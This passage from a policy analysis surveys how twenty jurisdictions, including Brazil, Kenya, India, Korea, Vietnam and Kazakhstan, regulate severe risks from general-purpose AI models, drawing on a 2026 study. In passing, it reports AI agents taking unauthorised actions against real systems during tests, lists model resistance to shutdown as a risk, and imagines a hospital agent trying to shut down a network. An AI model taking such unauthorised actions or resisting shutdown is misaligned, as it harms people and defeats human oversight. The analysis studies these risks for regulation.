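Governments also have political reasons to keep control. Vietnam, whose agencies must keep companies' source code secret, may not want to pass it to a laboratory run by its neighbours. Companies could object too, especially if one of the neighbouring governments owns a competitor. A government that uses AI in policing would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors examine those systems, although its citizens might benefit most from an outside check.

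A workable compromise would be a laboratory that tests systems when a national authority asks and leaves the decision to that authority. ASEAN's AI safety network, so far a way to share research and expertise, could develop into such a laboratory. Each country's courts would also need to accept the laboratory's reports as evidence, or the national authority would have to repeat the tests before punishing anyone.

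## Mapping safety rules for general-purpose models

A shared laboratory could test a Vietnamese bank's lending tool thoroughly without finding out what else the general-purpose model inside it can do. For example, testing loan decisions would not show whether the model would help a user write malware.

Safety norms are rules aimed at severe risks of this kind. They impose four main duties:

- to assess severe risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon or resists attempts to shut it down
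- to test what the model can do
- to avoid certain capabilities or uses altogether
- to report serious incidents to an authority

Rules on how people use a finished product are narrower than rules on the model behind it. A bank's duty to explain a refused loan, for example, protects the applicant but applies only to lending. A model gets its capabilities from training, and every product built on it inherits them, so the same danger can exist in hundreds of products that each look harmless.

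In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. Kenya, for example, has no law in force requiring developers to report such events to its government.

### How Schwab and colleagues made their map

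The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues is the most detailed survey of these rules. It covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Seven are in Latin America, Africa or South Asia: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa.

The researchers read official texts published by 30 July 2026. They included a text if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or set rules on risks specific to such models. They then split each text into provisions, usually one per section, and recorded who had to do what and whether the law could compel them.

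The dataset also records absences, such as when a completed search found no reporting duty in a country. This distinguishes countries with no rule from those that nobody checked. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each country. The dataset contains 382 provisions from 101 texts, and 205 absences.

An AI model helped extract about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Other limits matter more. The study counts provisions, which shows how much a government has written but not how demanding the rules are, and it includes bills that may never pass. The researchers also based their four categories partly on the EU AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well.

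### Few rules bind the developer

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU, with 26, and Brazil, with 18, have more than half of the binding provisions. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

| Area | What the study found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
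| Risk assessment | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions; public authorities bear 46 per cent of the duties | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the result with a named authority |
| Testing | 136 provisions; 90 involve self-assessment | Only six are in binding law |
| Prohibitions | 127, of which 90 target uses, 24 capabilities and 13 harmful outcomes | 56 per cent name no way to detect a breach |
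| Incident reporting | 27 provisions | Ten jurisdictions have no duty of their own |

A regulator can check a model for a banned capability before its release, but can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. Capability bans would therefore prevent more harm, yet only about a fifth of them are binding, compared with about half of the use bans. Nineteen of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. Only one prohibition in the whole sample covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities.

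The testing rules have a similar gap. Many texts specify a type of test but do not define what result would count as a failure. "Human uplift" testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, appears only in the EU's code of practice and the British institute's testing approach.

According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Its detailed findings, however, list Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act as such a duty, which makes Korea a disputed exception. The study identifies no such duty in any of the seven countries in Latin America, Africa and South Asia.

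Schwab and colleagues check whether incident-reporting provisions specify an authority to receive the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions in the sample have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazilian courts.

### Korea's threshold for powerful models

Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in the sample to have imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models through their own legislation. Both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, to help decide which models to cover.

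The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the provider can contest this. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and its rules cover a model only if it is also state of the art and meets a severity test. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's presumption but outside Korea's rules.

If Kenya copied the EU's numerical threshold and Nigeria copied Korea's, they could classify the same model differently even though both wanted to regulate dangerous models. They could at least negotiate over the numbers. Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions that define these models instead use a written description, the type of content a model produces, or both, and these definitions are harder to align.

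Korea's law requires companies to assess and manage risks but does not name any catastrophic ones, such as help with weapons. It also has no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only Korean reporting provision the study found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, and it covers incidents that could threaten the financial system. A draft notice for developers of the most powerful models, out for consultation in the summer of 2026, may close part of the gap.

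Korea shows that a country can impose binding rules on model providers without hosting a frontier developer, but Korea has more bargaining power than most countries. It ranks fourth of nineteen on the study's measure of national weight, which includes economic size, computing resources and diplomacy. Peru and Kenya rank in the last two places.

### Laws and drafts in seven countries

| Country | In force | Only proposed |
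|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 18 binding provisions in criminal, court and election rules | General AI bill with duties for providers |
| Chile | None | Bill covering assessment, testing and prohibitions |
| India | One binding set of rules, for online intermediaries; eight non-binding texts | No bill counted |
| Kenya | Non-binding texts only | Senate bill with assessment and testing duties |
| Nigeria | None | Bill covering assessment and testing |
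| Peru | Prohibitions in a criminal statute | No bill counted |
| South Africa | None | None, after the government withdrew its draft policy |

Brazil has the second-largest number of binding provisions in the sample, but the ones the study describes do not apply to companies that train models. The National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, regulates how judges and their staff use AI. Courts must report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the council can order corrections. An election rule applies to people who distribute synthetic campaign material. The study treats the court rules as binding, although its reference list labels them soft law, so Brazil's lead over other countries may be smaller than it looks.

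The stalled Brazilian bill would go further by placing assessment and reporting duties on providers. But sector authorities would set the deadline for reporting incidents, and until they did, providers would have no deadline to meet.

India has five reporting provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but none applies to a model's provider. The only binding one covers intermediaries, such as social networks, when users' material involves an offence that another law already requires them to report. Intermediaries that fail to act lose their legal protection from liability for what users post. India has also chosen not to attach penalties to its planned national database of AI incidents, so that companies will be more willing to contribute. That might produce more reports than the threat of a fine would, though companies could still withhold embarrassing incidents.

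Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and have a regulator accredit auditors. Nigeria's bill would also provide for accredited auditors and would require a minister to report on compliance every year. An earlier Nigerian bill, described by Okolo and Raji, would have required companies to assess and reduce risks but did not sort those risks into levels.

In one passage, the study says the Brazilian, Chilean, Kenyan and Nigerian bills include reporting duties for providers, but its country results list no such duty for Chile or Nigeria. Kenya's only entry is a promise in its national strategy to set up a channel. Of the four bills, only Brazil's clearly covers incident reporting by providers.

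Peru shows why AI laws should not be counted as safety laws. It legislated on AI before any other country in this group, yet the study found no Peruvian definition of general-purpose AI and no duty to assess, test or report on such models. The only Peruvian rules it recorded are prohibitions. Peru's high-risk rules on hiring and credit may protect people well, but they do not require anyone to test whether a chatbot can help with a cyberattack.

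### The same tests in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and El Salvador

The study's sample leaves out three of the four countries with early AI laws. Vietnam's law mentions general-purpose models only as something for the state to fund and develop, and does not define them. Kazakhstan's law defines an AI model as software made "to perform specialized tasks", which is almost the opposite of a general-purpose model. Kazakh officials will presumably still apply the law to chatbots, but its drafters do not seem to have had such models in mind.

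| Test | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks | Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks; state agencies that use them must write impact reports | Owners and holders must assess the risks of every system |
| Test the model | Conformity assessment of high-risk systems, not of models as such | Audits, optional for most systems |
| Ban capabilities or uses | Bans on harmful purposes | Bans on "functional capabilities", mostly resembling EU bans on uses |
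| Report serious incidents | Developers and providers must notify the authorities | No duty to notify an authority |

Vietnam's strongest safety rule is its duty to report incidents, because it applies to developers as well as providers. After a serious incident, both must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, according to VGP's translation. Baker McKenzie notes that developers have almost no other kind of duty, since most of the others fall on providers and deployers.

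Vietnam's definition of a serious incident includes an event that only "poses a risk" of significant harm. If a hospital's AI agent in Vietnam tried to shut down a critical network and an engineer stopped it in time, the hospital's supplier would probably have to report the event. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of their twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, so Vietnam goes further on this point than any of them.

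The implementing decree also requires providers and deployers to keep the relevant logs and send a follow-up report within 15 days, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) reports that the initial 72-hour deadline for urgent incidents is looser than the government first planned. The authorities can suspend or recall a dangerous system, but the lack of specific penalties and the law's uncertain reach abroad weaken the reporting duty.

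Vietnam's bans are less clear. They target uses, forbidding people to develop or use AI for purposes such as harmful deception, but the lecturer Jeff Nijsse reads them as covering systems that are merely capable of making non-consensual explicit images. Nguyen Duc Lam, an adviser at the Institute of Policy Studies in Hanoi, told Le that the user, not OpenAI, would be responsible for illegal content made with ChatGPT, provided that deepfakes are correctly labeled. A developer that followed Lam's reading might do much less to prevent misuse than one that followed Nijsse's.

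Kazakhstan words its prohibitions as bans on capabilities, which auditors must look for. The bans cover manipulation, social scoring and similar practices, but do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or systems that escape human control.

An earlier draft of Kazakhstan's law came closer to addressing loss of control. Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* quotes a ban on creating and releasing systems that make decisions regardless of preset limits and that their owners cannot control. The enacted law contains no such ban, only its category of highly autonomous systems. The ban might have been difficult to apply, since a simple automatic trading program can also act before anyone can intervene, but it was the clause most relevant to severe AI risk.

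In Kazakhstan, owners of AI systems do not have to send their risk assessments to a regulator. According to EY (2025), an owner who fails to manage the risks of a high-risk system can be fined only if harm follows, and a large company's first fine is about US$850. A proper evaluation of an advanced model would cost far more.

El Salvador's promotional decree contains little that any of the four tests can measure. Safety rules would more likely appear in a later resolution from the country's AI agency.

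### A treaty, testing institutes and a code

Countries without their own safety norms could still adopt some from abroad. The most formal route is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the only binding international AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American, including Peru and Uruguay, and most of the others were rich democracies. No country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee in 2025, after the text was final.

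The convention calls for governments to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems in general. It does not mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that it imposes no duty specific to general-purpose models on any signatory. Uruguay's signature is therefore stronger evidence of its commitment to human rights than of its rules for frontier developers.

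National testing institutes offer a more practical route. They cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes Kenya. Eleven of the jurisdictions in the study have a body that evaluates AI, but India is the only one of the seven Latin American, African and South Asian countries that does. Through the network, a small country can learn how to run tests and interpret others' results.

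These institutes can rarely compel anyone to cooperate. The British institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot order a company to fix the faults it finds. Of the eleven bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also depend on voluntary access, and evaluators report that developers often give them only days to test a model. If the British institute found a serious fault, its Kenyan partners might hear about it, but they would have no legal power to keep the model off the Kenyan market.

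The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) contains the most detailed safety measures of the three. Its Safety and Security chapter covers risks such as major accidents, loss of control and help with weapons. Companies that sign the code agree to specific practices for assessing those risks and reporting incidents, and can use it to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

The code binds only the companies that sign it. The EU's 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to make the code generally valid across the Union. The Act itself still binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, but its duties are much less detailed. If a company declines to sign, a government in Lima or Nairobi cannot assume that the company follows the code's practices.

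The code's measures may reach other countries anyway, because changes to a model remain in place wherever it is used. Iradukunda suggests that governments could also keep a database of AI incidents, sorted by the code's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office. The office can demand information from a provider, test the model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Kenya, for example, could then bring a local incident to a regulator with power over the developer.

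Iradukunda acknowledges that the better-resourced partner would set the agenda, and that the AI Office has too few resources for its own work. A report of an incident in Nairobi might wait behind many from Paris and Berlin. Sending the report would still take Kenya little effort, and the same fault could be affecting Europeans.

### Should small markets bind frontier developers?

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people use AI. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his case, even the EU has repeatedly delayed its rules, and its enforcement against the largest developers is politically fragile. The United States regards control over its AI industry as a strategic interest and is unlikely to let foreign governments constrain it. Leicht considers attempts to constrain it counterproductive, and thinks countries without frontier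 developers risk suffering AI's disruption while receiving few of its benefits.

This argument is strongest for a country as small as El Salvador. If a costly test drove a developer away, Salvadoran users would lose the product, and the model would be no safer anywhere else. By contrast, the government can directly regulate how the country's hospitals, banks and police use AI.

Most countries in the study already do roughly what Leicht recommends. Their rules usually apply to public agencies, platforms, banks and other organisations that existing regulators can reach. The exceptions are mainly draft rules in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, which include some of the most demanding duties for developers. Several countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules instead.

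The case for binding developers begins with the limits of rules on use. A Peruvian ban on AI-assisted cyberattacks does not stop someone in another country from attacking a Peruvian hospital. Only safeguards in the model, or in the service that provides it, can make such an attack harder before it begins. Rules on use also depend on local companies that may have no way of knowing what a rented model can do.

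Schwab and colleagues think governments can fill particular gaps without waiting for a treaty, though they do not argue that every country should write its own frontier AI law. For example, they think a government could give an existing testing body the power to act on its findings, or name someone to monitor an existing ban. These steps would help India or Korea more than Peru or Nigeria, which have no testing body to strengthen.

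A small country could start by asking developers for information. Kenya, for example, could require a developer selling there to submit the safety evaluation it has already prepared for the EU, which would take little extra work, and to report serious incidents to Kenya as well. Vietnam's reporting duty is an early version of this approach, but it is not yet clear whether foreign developers will comply.

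Governments can also set conditions as customers. Japan's guideline for buying generative AI requires testing before release and again after a major update. It creates no general legal duty, but a supplier that ignores it risks losing government contracts. Several small countries could agree on the same evidence requirements, which would offer a larger market to companies that met them. Purchasing conditions would not cover a model that people download for free, since its developer may have no contract with anyone in the country.
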